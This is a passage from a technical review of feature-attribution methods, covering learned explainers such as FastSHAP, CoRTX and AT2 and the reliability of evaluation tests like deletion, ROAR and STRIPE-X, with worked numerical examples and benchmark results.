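Covert and colleagues also compared the two approaches at equal compute. KernelSHAP used 2,440 model evaluations per image, the SHAP library's default for 196 features. The explainer's training labels used 2,257 evaluations per image, and the remaining compute allowed up to 50 training epochs. The explainer had lower error than KernelSHAP for training sets of 250 to about 10,000 images, and its advantage grew with the size of the set. It was also more accurate on unseen images for most training-set sizes.

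The compute count doesn't include labelling the validation images, which matters most for the small training sets. If the run with 250 training images used all 1,962 validation images, labelling them took nearly eight times as many evaluations as labelling the training set. With the full training set, the validation images add only about a fifth to the evaluations needed for labelling, so the result for large datasets is more reliable.

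In a separate comparison, FastSHAP and the explainer trained on noisy labels had similar errors at each compute budget, and FastSHAP was slightly more accurate at the largest one. Training on noisy labels is more convenient because the loss is ordinary regression and the labels can come from any unbiased estimator. Someone who has already sampled rough attributions for a whole dataset can improve them by fitting a network to them, using a small fraction of the compute that the sampling took.

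### Other attribution methods

Covert and colleagues also tried LIME and the Banzhaf value, which is the visible-minus-hidden difference that RISE's outputs yield at p = 0.5. Both were harder to learn. When about half the image is visible, showing one more patch often changes nothing, so most images have scores near zero, and the squared error depends mainly on the few images with much larger scores. The explainer for Banzhaf values had a lower squared error than the labels it was trained on, but it ranked the patches within an image less accurately.

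Scaling every label to the same length improved the ranking but biased the labels, because the scaling factor comes from the noisy label itself. The explainer's squared error was also higher than that of the labels. An explainer trained on rough RISE maps could have the same problem.

The experiments did not include Integrated Gradients, GradSHAP or RISE. By the same reasoning, GradSHAP and RISE could supply training labels, because their errors come from random draws and average out. Integrated Gradients with a few evenly spaced steps is less suitable, because it repeats the same error every time. In the earlier ReLU example, five steps gave 0.80 instead of the correct value of 1, and an explainer trained on those labels would learn 0.80.

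The approach also worked for estimating how much each training example contributes to a model's accuracy. On CIFAR-10, labels computed from five samples each had a correlation of 0.58 with the reference values, and the network trained on them reached 0.81. On two tabular datasets, the benefit was small with 250 training examples and grew as the number approached 10,000. The main difficulty is that nobody can predict how many queries each label needs for the explainer to reach a given accuracy.

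### A few accurate labels

*CoRTX* (Chuang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) takes the opposite approach and uses accurate labels for only 5% to 25% of the inputs. It first trains a network without labels. For each input, it makes many masked copies and picks the one for which the explained model's output is closest to its output for the original. The network learns to give that copy and the original similar internal representations, and to give other inputs different ones. A small output network then learns from the labels to turn the representations into attributions.

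The first stage relies on the idea that inputs with similar outputs have similar attributions. This isn't always true, since an image showing only the head and one showing only the fleece could get the same probability of "sheep". The paper proves an upper limit on the difference between the attributions, but that limit stays above zero even when the outputs are identical. The experimental evidence is better, since choosing the copy with the closest output worked better on the census table than choosing one at random.

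With 25% of the labels, CoRTX was about as accurate on the census data as sampling random orders with 512 evaluations or KernelSHAP with 1,024. With 5% of the labels on CIFAR-10, its exclusion AUC of 0.373 was better than FastSHAP's, and its inclusion AUC of 0.774 was about the same. Integrated Gradients again did worse than both methods.

Chuang and colleagues conclude that high-quality labels help a great deal, even when only 5% of inputs have them. But they count labels rather than queries. An exact label for the 13 features in their version of the census data takes 8,192 evaluations, so labelling 5% of the inputs takes an average of 410 per input over the whole training set. That is close to the 512 per image in the runs of *Stochastic Amortization* that used the fewest queries. CoRTX's first stage also needs queries. On the bankruptcy data, the model had to evaluate 300 masked copies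 of each input to find the one with the closest output. CoRTX therefore saves labels but not necessarily computation. Covert and colleagues leave open whether a fixed budget is better spent on many noisy labels or on fewer accurate ones.

### Finding the inputs that need sampling

A learned explainer can have a low average error and still give poor attributions for some inputs. *Selective Explanations* (Monteiro Paes, Wei and Calmon, 2024) gives the example of a pizzeria review that a classifier labelled as negative. The reference attribution marked the words "not amazing" as evidence for that label, but the learned explainer missed them and wrongly highlighted "better than". The paper's method tries to detect such inputs and uses sampling only for them.

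They tested two signals for detecting a bad explanation:

- **Deep uncertainty:** train 20 explainers that differ only in their random seed, and measure how much their scores for an input vary.
- **Learned uncertainty:** train another network to predict the squared distance between the explainer's scores and a sampled attribution.

The second signal needs only one extra network, but its training target includes the sampling noise. It may therefore flag an input because sampling is noisy there, even though the explainer does well. Neither signal requires accurate attributions, since needing them would defeat the purpose.

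The user chooses the share of inputs that should get the explainer's answer directly, and the method sets a threshold on the signal accordingly. Inputs above the threshold get a weighted average of the two estimates:

λ × learned attribution + (1 − λ) × sampled attribution

The method groups inputs by their signal and chooses a λ for each group that brings the average closest to a second, independent sampling run. Suppose the explainer has a mean squared error of 0.03 in some group and sampling has 0.06. If the two errors are unrelated, the best λ is 0.06/(0.03 + 0.06) = ⅔, and the error of the average is

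(⅔)² × 0.03 + (⅓)² × 0.06 = 0.02

This is lower than the error of either estimate, so even a poor sampled attribution can help.

### Results for the worst-served inputs

Monteiro Paes and colleagues used two tabular datasets, one of census data and one of data on news articles, and two text datasets. The text models were a BERT classifier that labeled Yelp reviews as positive or not and a RoBERTa classifier that detected toxic statements. The tabular explainers were small networks trained on noisy labels, as in *Stochastic Amortization*. The text explainers were linear functions of the models' word embeddings. All the training labels came from 12 random orders.

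The table gives the mean squared error of the explainers before any extra sampling. The last column follows from the other two:

| Dataset | All inputs | Half with the best predicted explanations | Other half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Census | 0.014 | under 0.003 | over 0.025 |
| News | 0.032 | under 0.025 | over 0.039 |
| Yelp reviews | 0.11 | under 0.07 | over 0.15 |
| Toxic statements | 0.032 | under 0.007 | over 0.057 |

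On the toxic statements, the error in the worse half was at least eight times that in the better half. On both text datasets, ranking by learned uncertainty identified the bad explanations almost as well as ranking by true error. The signals were less useful on the news data, where the two halves differed less.

Averaging the sampled attributions with the explainer's worked better than replacing the explainer's with the sampled ones. On the news data and the toxic statements, the sampled attributions were less accurate than the explainer's, so using them alone made the results worse, but the weighted average still reduced the error.

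Sampling for 20% of the inputs consistently improved the worst explanations. On the Yelp reviews, the worst 4% of explanations then had a better rank correlation with the reference than the worst 10% had before. In a separate test on the same data, sampling for 20% of the reviews raised the average rank correlation from 0.2 to more than 0.3. This is a large improvement, but at 0.3 the order of the words still matches the reference only weakly.

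The signals are designed to detect a large squared error, not a bad ranking. Some explanations had a large squared error but ranked the words well, and even a perfect signal of this kind would miss some badly ranked inputs. Someone who cares mainly about the ranking could train the learned signal to predict rank correlation instead. The reference for the text datasets is also an approximation, computed from about 8,000 KernelSHAP evaluations per text.

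### Average cost and waiting time

Suppose a learned explainer answers 80% of inputs with one pass and each of the other 20% gets 1,000 queries. All inputs need the first pass, so the average is

1 + 0.2 × 1,000 = 201

model runs per input, about a fifth of the cost of sampling for every input. More generally, if a share α of inputs needs no sampling and the rest get n queries each, the average is 1 + (1 − α)n. For an average of 50 with n = 1,000, α must be 95.1%. Deep uncertainty adds 19 more explainer passes for every input, which would raise the average of 201 to 220.

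Nearly all of the compute goes to the sampled inputs. A faster explainer would hardly reduce it, while sampling for 10% of inputs instead of 20% would halve it. The realistic alternative to selective sampling is to give every input about 200 queries. On the toxic statements, selective sampling did better with an average of 1,000 queries than sampling every input did with about 6,000.

The average is a poor guide to how long any one user waits. In the FEX timing test, an explainer pass took 7 milliseconds and RISE took 2.6 milliseconds per masked image. At those speeds, 80% of users would wait 7 milliseconds and the other 20% would wait about 2.6 seconds, roughly 370 times as long, while the average would be 0.53 seconds. If a page shows ten explanations, there is an 89% chance that at least one needs sampling, so most pages would take as long to finish as if all ten did.

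A service could show the learned explanation first and replace it when the sampling finishes. But the first explanation is probably poor for the inputs that need sampling, and users may act on it before it changes. For overnight reports, the uneven times don't matter and the lower average saves time. A service with a strict time limit has to cap n for the slowest inputs, whatever the average is.

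### Large language models

The two text models in *Selective Explanations* are small by current standards and produce a single label. For models that write whole answers, the user must first decide what to explain, such as the next token or the complete answer, and whether the features are tokens, sentences or documents. Each query also takes much more compute. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* describes path methods such as Integrated Gradients as too compute-intensive for a model with a trillion parameters. *Beyond Surface Alignment* reports that even for a BERT-based classifier, estimating Shapley values took an average of 3.47 seconds per text, more than 150 times as long as one forward pass. The scores still varied considerably with the random seed.

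Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, avoid a separate explainer network. Their method, AT2, uses attention weights, the numbers with which each attention head in a transformer weights the earlier tokens when it processes a new one. The language model computes these anyway. The score of a sentence or token s in the prompt is

score(s) = Σₕ θₕ × Aₕ(s)

where Aₕ(s) is the total weight of head h on s, averaged over the tokens of the response, and θₕ is a learned coefficient. Some heads are good indicators of what the model used and others aren't, so a plain average over all heads can be very inaccurate.

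AT2 learns the coefficients from 2,000 example prompts and their responses. It runs the model 32 times on each example, hiding a random half of the tokens each time, for a total of about 64,000 forward passes. It then adjusts the coefficients to maximize the correlation between the summed scores of the visible tokens and the model's probability of giving the original response. Thirty-two masks are too few to estimate the scores for a single example well, but training pools the results from many examples, as in *Stochastic Amortization*.

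Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested AT2 on Llama-3.1-8B, Phi-3.5-Mini and a 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1. They mainly compared it with a method that fits a separate linear model to each example, using 32 to 256 masked runs. They measured how much less likely the response became when they removed the five highest-scored parts of the prompt, and how well the scores predicted the effect of random removals. AT2 performed about as well as the per-example method and consistently better than both the plain gradient and average attention. Coefficients learned from a general dataset worked about as well as those learned from the task itself.

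Once trained, AT2 takes less than half the time of one forward pass, even when it must recompute the attention weights. The per-example method needs at least 32 forward passes for similar quality, so AT2 makes up for the computation used in training after about 2,000 responses, or about 250 if the per-example method uses 256 passes. Both figures are far below the 59,000 images FEX needed to make up for its training when compared with Integrated Gradients, partly because AT2 learns only one coefficient for each attention head.

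AT2's scores can also improve answers. On HotpotQA, where each question requires two passages mixed in with many irrelevant ones, the model answered better without the passages that had the lowest AT2 scores. This worked better than removing passages based on scores from the per-example method with 32 runs.

AT2 needs the attention weights, so customers of a closed model can't use it. The tests did not include Integrated Gradients, GradSHAP or RISE. AT2 is more than eight times as fast as one backward pass, so Integrated Gradients with 100 steps would take at least 800 times as long as AT2, but its scores might be better or worse than AT2's.

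The survey *Towards Transparent AI* (2025) describes other methods for decoder-only models, which process text from left to right. Attributive Masking Learning explains a prediction by learning a mask over the input. Progressive Inference, which is for classifiers, has a single-pass version that scores each token by the change in the model's prediction after that token. A second version applies KernelSHAP to several masked inputs, which gives better attributions but takes more computation. In both versions, the model's prediction after half a text may differ from what it would predict if the rest were masked.

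*Matryoshka attribution* (2026) compares a learned method with Integrated Gradients and expected gradients at an equal budget of 2,000 backward passes each, but it scores the model's internal components instead of the words in the prompt. It measures how well the model performs a task when only the highest-ranked components are active, and higher is better. The learned method did best on all the tasks, but its margin varied widely. On simple subject-verb agreement, it scored 1.12, against 1.10 for Integrated Gradients and 1.09 for expected gradients. On addition, it scored 1.89, against 1.20 and 1.18.

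## Whether the scores used in these comparisons can be trusted

The comparisons with learned explainers relied mostly on masking tests, such as deletion, and on overlap with labelled objects. As mentioned earlier, the output in a masking test may drop because the masked image looks unnatural, and overlap scores favour explanations that highlight the object even if the classifier relied on the background.

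The two kinds of score can give different rankings. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* tested four classifiers on photographs of damaged products in which people had outlined the damage. With each classifier's usual explanation method, a small vision transformer had the best overlap with the outlines (0.244) but the worst deletion score (0.770).

### Masked images

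The deletion test must replace the removed pixels with something. Brunke and colleagues compared a RISE map with a Grad-CAM map for a photograph of a flamingo, using two fills, the average colour of the training data and a blurred copy of the photograph. Which map scored better depended on the fill. Demonstrations on single images like this one don't show how often changing the fill would reverse a ranking based on average scores over thousands of images.

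A blurred fill avoids blank holes and takes almost no compute, but it can leave some of the evidence in place. Brunke and colleagues found that with the mild blurs used in earlier papers, the class probability could stay well above zero even when the whole image was blurred, so they used a stronger blur.

Another solution is to train a separate evaluation network on randomly masked images and measure its predictions instead of the original classifier's. EVAL-X, from *Have We Learned to Explain?* (2021), works this way, and so did the image test in the FastSHAP paper. The network then predicts on the kind of images it was trained on, but the extra training takes time, about six hours for FastSHAP's similar surrogate on CIFAR-10. The scores also describe the evaluation network, which may rely on different pixels from the original classifier.

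The evaluation network can be inaccurate too. In *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding*, Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath (2024) point to an experiment on photographs of the retina in which small selections of the image scored higher than the whole image. They attribute this to errors in the network's predictions.

### Retraining after removal

ROAR (remove and retrain), which Hooker and colleagues proposed in 2019, retrains the classifier itself:

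1. Compute attributions for every image in the training and test sets.
2. Remove a fixed share of each image's pixels, starting with the highest-scored ones.
3. Retrain the classifier from scratch on the altered images.
4. Measure its accuracy. A lower accuracy counts in favour of the attribution method.

This takes a lot of computation. At the speeds in the FEX timing test, computing Integrated Gradients for all 1.3 million ImageNet training images would take nearly five days on one processor, and RISE with 4,000 masks would take about five months. The model must also be retrained for each combination of method and share of pixels removed.

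The retrained classifier is also a different model. Suppose either the head or the fleece is enough to recognise a sheep, but the original classifier uses only the head. A correct attribution ranks the head first. When the head is removed, the new classifier learns to use the fleece, so its accuracy stays high and the correct attribution gets a bad score.

Hooker and colleagues found that many popular attribution methods did no better than random under ROAR. Cai, Ardoin and colleagues reproduced this on three image datasets in *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation Under the Retraining Scheme*. With 90% of the pixels removed, Integrated Gradients, SmoothGrad and the plain gradient all did worse than a random ordering of the pixels.

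They think the sign of the scores causes much of this. ROAR removes the pixels with the highest scores first, so pixels with large negative scores stay in the image and can still help identify the object. Suppose a classifier starts with equal scores for "sheep" and "goat", and a patch of wool adds 1 to the sheep score and 2 to the goat score. After the softmax, the probability of "sheep" falls from 0.5 to 0.27, so the wool gets a negative attribution for "sheep", even though a retrained classifier can still use it to tell sheep from cars.

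Cai and colleagues keep the highest-scored pixels, remove the rest and retrain the classifier, so higher accuracy is better. Their fastest version retrains only the classifier's final layer, on 10% of the data and for 10% of the usual training epochs, which makes it about 100 times faster than full retraining. Integrated Gradients came first on all three datasets in every version that kept the highest-scored pixels.

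Theory led Cai and colleagues to expect Integrated Gradients to win, so they count its win in favour of their tests. That means the win isn't independent evidence for Integrated Gradients. The tests also fill removed pixels with the reference input that Integrated Gradients uses, which may favour it over the two methods that have no reference input.

### Methods that resemble the test

RISE, like the deletion and insertion tests, uses the classifier's output on masked images, while Integrated Gradients explains a change along a path. The two methods can rank features differently even with unlimited queries. Take

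F(x₁, x₂) = x₁ · x₂² + 0.1 · x₁

with the input (1, 1), where the output is 1.1, and the reference input (0, 0). The exact scores are:

| Method | Score of x₁ | Score of x₂ | Output after removing the top-ranked feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 0.43 | 0.67 | 0.1 |
| RISE | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0 |

RISE scores better on the deletion test, but neither ranking is wrong. Integrated Gradients ranks x₂ first because the output depends on the square of x₂, so it changes faster with x₂ than with x₁ along most of the path. RISE ranks x₁ first because the output is zero whenever x₁ is hidden.

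FEX has a larger advantage because its training rewards come from masked images. According to Cai and colleagues, Wang and Wang showed in 2024 that directly optimising scores like deletion can produce removal orders that change the prediction as much as possible but don't reflect how the model behaves. An excellent deletion score is therefore weak evidence that a method trained on a similar objective explains the model well.

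This resemblance isn't a problem if the user wants to know which parts of an image the classifier needs when the rest is hidden, because a masking method and a masking test both address that question. FEX also had the best overlap with the labelled outlines, so its lead doesn't depend entirely on masking.

The resemblance also doesn't guarantee a good score. With 100 queries each, RISE had a worse positive AUC than Integrated Gradients. Brunke and colleagues also found that a RISE map made by filling hidden pixels with the average colour did better in a deletion test that used a blurred fill than in one that used the average colour. This is only one example, and the blur might have lowered the model's output faster for any map.

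### Explanations that encode the class

Some learned explainers select a few pixels and pass only those to a second network, the predictor. If the two networks are trained together, the explainer can learn to signal the class through the positions of the pixels it selects. Suppose it may select only one pixel and the predictor has to tell sheep from cows. The explainer receives the whole image, so it can identify the animal, then select the top-left pixel for a sheep and the bottom-right pixel for a cow. The predictor learns which position goes with which animal, so its predictions are accurate even though the selected pixel may show only background and be useless as an explanation.

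*Have We Learned to Explain?*, by several of the researchers who later developed FastSHAP, found this behaviour in L2X, which trains the two networks together. On images of handwritten digits, L2X's predictor was 96.0% accurate with one pixel per image. EVAL-X was 11.4% accurate with the same pixels, close to the 10% expected from guessing. It had been trained on random masks, so it could not have learned the code.

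Under Puli and colleagues' more general definition, an explanation encodes if knowing which features it selected changes the probability of the label, even when the values of those features are already known. *Local Feature Selection without Label or Feature Leakage* (2024) defines label leakage in nearly the same way.

One of their examples has three features, a, b and c, each 0 or 1 with equal probability. If c is 1, the label equals a in 90% of cases. If c is 0, the label equals b in 90% of cases. An explanation that selects a when c is 1 and b when c is 0 never selects c, but the choice between a and b reveals the value of c. Someone who knows only that a is 1 should conclude that the label is 1 with 70% probability. Someone who also knows that the explanation selected a can infer that c is 1, which raises the probability to 90%.

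ROAR gives this selection a perfect score, because the features left behind contain no information about the label. EVAL-X measures the average log-probability of the label given only the selected values, so it detects part of the problem. STRIPE-X, the test that Puli and colleagues propose, starts from the EVAL-X score and subtracts 20 times the information about the label that the choice of features adds. In this example, the scores work out as follows, and higher is better:

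| Selected features | EVAL-X | STRIPE-X |
|---|---|---|
| c, plus whichever of a and b matters | −0.33 | −0.33 |
| Only whichever of a and b matters | −0.44 | −2.48 |
| Always a | −0.61 | −0.61 |
| Always c | −0.69 | −0.69 |

EVAL-X ranks the complete explanation first but places the encoding one above the two that always select the same feature, while STRIPE-X ranks the encoding one last. A STRIPE-X score below −0.69, the score for guessing between two equally common labels, indicates encoding. But STRIPE-X requires training additional networks to estimate the penalty, and because of the factor of 20, a small error in that estimate can give a non-encoding explanation a poor score.

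REAL-X, a learned explainer from the 2021 paper, trains its predictor on random masks to prevent this kind of code. Puli and colleagues tested it on images with four patches, in which a colour determined which of two animal patches supplied the label. REAL-X selected the relevant animal patch and left out the colour in every image. But it could select only one patch, and a complete explanation needs both the colour and the animal.

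Training the explainer and predictor together is therefore the riskiest arrangement. FastSHAP avoids it because its surrogate trains on random masks and its explainer doesn't influence which sets of features the loss uses. In FEX, the explainer does influence the masks, but the classifier stays fixed, so it can't learn to infer a label from the explainer's choice of mask. The FEX explainer could still learn to produce mask shapes that the classifier happens to respond to strongly, such as an oval patch on grey, which a classifier may label a balloon.

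Keeping only the top-ranked features can hide information, whichever method ranks them. The ranking depends on the whole input, including the parts that are left out, as the selection did in the three-feature example.

*Don't be fooled* (2023) describes a related problem with methods that explain the predicted class. They can leave out evidence against that class and make the prediction look more certain than it is. Suppose a photograph contains a sheep and a cow, and the classifier gives "sheep" a probability of 0.6. An attribution for "sheep" ranks the cow's pixels last, so partway through the insertion test only the sheep is visible and the probability may rise to 0.9. This improves the attribution's insertion score, even though the probability for the full photograph is only 0.6. Integrated Gradients, GradSHAP, RISE and FEX can all get better insertion scores in this way.

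Encoding also occurs in explanations that language models write. Puli and colleagues tested Llama 3 on short reviews such as "My day was resplendent and the movie was hollow", each followed by a sentence that either left the adjectives unchanged or told the reader to swap them. They asked the model for the sentiment towards the film and all the words its answer depended on. In more than 70% of cases, the model selected the correct adjective but not the sentence that determined which adjective applied. The STRIPE-X score was −2.78.

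### A benchmark with known attributions

Researchers who generate their own data know which features determine the label, so they can check attributions against those features without masking anything. Katakam (2026) built three such datasets for *AGOP-IxG*, each with 5,000 rows, 20 features and three classes. Only five or six of the features affect the label. The label is the class with the highest score after some random noise is added. The scores are weighted sums in the linear dataset, while the sparse dataset uses formulas such as sin(x₀) + x₁² and the interaction dataset uses formulas such as x₀x₁ + x₂.

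Katakam trained a neural network on each dataset and explained its correct predictions on the test data. Integrated Gradients used 50 steps and started from the average of the training data. AGOP-IxG is Katakam's own method, which filters the gradient to keep the directions in which the network's output varied most on the training data. The table gives the average rank correlation with the known attributions, where higher is better, and the share of the attribution that went to noise features, where lower is better:

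| Method | Linear, correlation | Sparse, correlation | Interaction, correlation | Linear, noise | Sparse, noise | Interaction, noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGOP-IxG | 0.707 | 0.516 | 0.534 | 0.066 | 0.244 | 0.402 |
| SHAP | 0.642 | 0.511 | 0.466 | 0.160 | 0.409 | 0.496 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.559 | 0.403 | 0.432 | 0.245 | 0.453 | 0.526 |
| Gradient × input | 0.521 | 0.400 | 0.431 | 0.299 | 0.461 | 0.536 |
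| LIME | 0.696 | 0.358 | 0.230 | 0.172 | 0.619 | 0.629 |

Integrated Gradients did better than spreading the attribution evenly across features, which would give 70% to 75% of it to noise features. On the two nonlinear datasets, it was barely better than multiplying a single gradient by the input, so using 50 gradients instead of one helped little by this measure.

But the known attributions describe the formula that generated the data, not the trained network. The network fitted its training data perfectly, including the random label noise, and was 84% to 92% accurate on the test data. It had probably learned to use some of the noise features, and if so, an accurate attribution should assign them importance. Even in the linear dataset, the network cannot recover the exact formula, because a feature that raises all three class scores equally never changes the label. Such a feature is still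 scored as important in the benchmark.

On the nonlinear datasets, the benchmark also defines each feature's correct score as the formula's gradient for that feature times the feature's distance from its average, which suits local gradient methods. For x₀x₁ + x₂ at the point (1, 1, 0.8), with zero as the average, the correct scores are 1, 1 and 0.8. Integrated Gradients gives 0.5, 0.5 and 0.8, which add up to the output of 1.8 but rank x₂ first instead of last. It would be marked down here even if the network had learned the formula exactly. The low correlations therefore don't measure how accurately Integrated Gradients computes its own scores. Katakam's own method is closer to the benchmark's definition.

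Katakam also ran a version of ROAR on two real datasets, one on incomes and one on credit card defaults. He averaged each method's attributions into a single ranking of the features before removing any, so this test measures how well a method ranks features overall, not how good its individual explanations are. On the income data, Integrated Gradients came first of the five methods and AGOP-IxG came last. On the credit data, AGOP-IxG came third and Integrated Gradients fourth. The differences were at most 0.01 on scores of about 0.4, too small to favour any method.

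### RISE as a control in factory inspection

The industrial audit uses RISE to find out whether a poor deletion score comes from the classifier or from the explanation method. RISE works the same way for every classifier, so a difference in scores between classifiers that disappears under RISE probably came from the method. The main dataset is wafer maps, simple images that mark the working and defective chips on a semiconductor wafer. Four classifiers sort them into nine classes.

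The audit first paired each classifier with a method suited to its structure. That was Grad-CAM for three of them and attention rollout, which combines the attention weights of all layers, for the vision transformer ViT-Tiny. It then applied RISE with 4,000 masks to all four. The table gives deletion scores on 198 wafer maps, where lower is better:

| Classifier | Usual method, zero fill | RISE, zero fill | Usual method, blurred fill |
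|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 0.486 | 0.091 | 0.559 |
| DenseNet121 | 0.544 | 0.130 | 0.681 |
| Swin-Tiny | 0.432 | 0.096 | 0.700 |
| ViT-Tiny | 0.221 | 0.093 | 0.693 |

The large differences between the classifiers nearly disappear when RISE produces the maps. The Grad-CAM maps for ResNet18 and DenseNet121 were about as good as a random order, which scored 0.498 and 0.508 respectively. The RISE scores show that both classifiers respond strongly to particular pixels, which Grad-CAM failed to find. An auditor can therefore run a slow method like RISE on a few hundred images to check a faster one.

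RISE and the deletion test both set hidden pixels to zero, which may explain part of RISE's lead. Zero is a sensible fill for wafer maps because it represents the background, while blurring can leave traces of a small cluster of defects. Still, the order of the usual methods changed with a blurred fill, and ViT-Tiny went from first to third. The audit did not run RISE with that fill, so it is unclear how much of its lead would remain.

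RISE also failed as a control on the photographs of damaged products. The classifiers only had to separate damaged products from intact ones. RISE's deletion scores ranged from 0.656 to 0.938 and were worse than Grad-CAM's for all three classifiers on which Grad-CAM was used. Finer masks didn't consistently help. The blank patches in the masks may have looked like damage, which would keep the probability of "damaged" high whatever the mask showed. RISE's map would then consist mostly of the counting noise that appears when the output is constant. The audit did not test this explanation, and it used only one training run per classifier on this dataset.

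### Results that change with the model

Cai and colleagues remark that the best method and its settings vary with the type of input, the architecture and the number of features. They did not test different settings, but their ImageNet results show how much the architecture can matter. They fine-tuned only each classifier's final layer, once on images that kept the highest-scored pixels and once on images that lost the pixels with the largest scores, whether positive or negative. The table gives the area between the two accuracy curves, where higher is better:

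| Method | ResNet50 | SwinT |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 2.84 | −5.02 |
| SmoothGrad | 9.58 | 14.43 |
| Gradient × input | 13.04 | 2.14 |
| Integrated Gradients | 21.50 | 3.31 |
| Expected gradients | 20.73 | 15.59 |
| Smoothed Integrated Gradients | 30.07 | 30.05 |

Expected gradients, which is GradSHAP without the optional noise, did about as well as Integrated Gradients on ResNet50, a convolutional network. It did far better on SwinT, a transformer, where Integrated Gradients was little better than random.

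Cai and colleagues suggest two causes. First, SwinT's output may be flat along most of the path, in which case most of the evenly spaced steps give uninformative gradients. The similar result for gradient × input, which uses only one point, fits this explanation. Second, features can cancel each other out. For example, Integrated Gradients gives both features zero for (x₁ − x₂)² at (1, 1) with the reference input (0, 0).

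Their example doesn't support the second explanation. The output is zero at both ends of the path, so any method that treats the two features equally and whose scores add up to the change in output must give both a score of zero. Averaging over noisy points, as Smoothed Integrated Gradients does, also gives zero when enough points are averaged. Running Integrated Gradients on SwinT with more steps, or with steps concentrated where the output changes, would directly test the first explanation.
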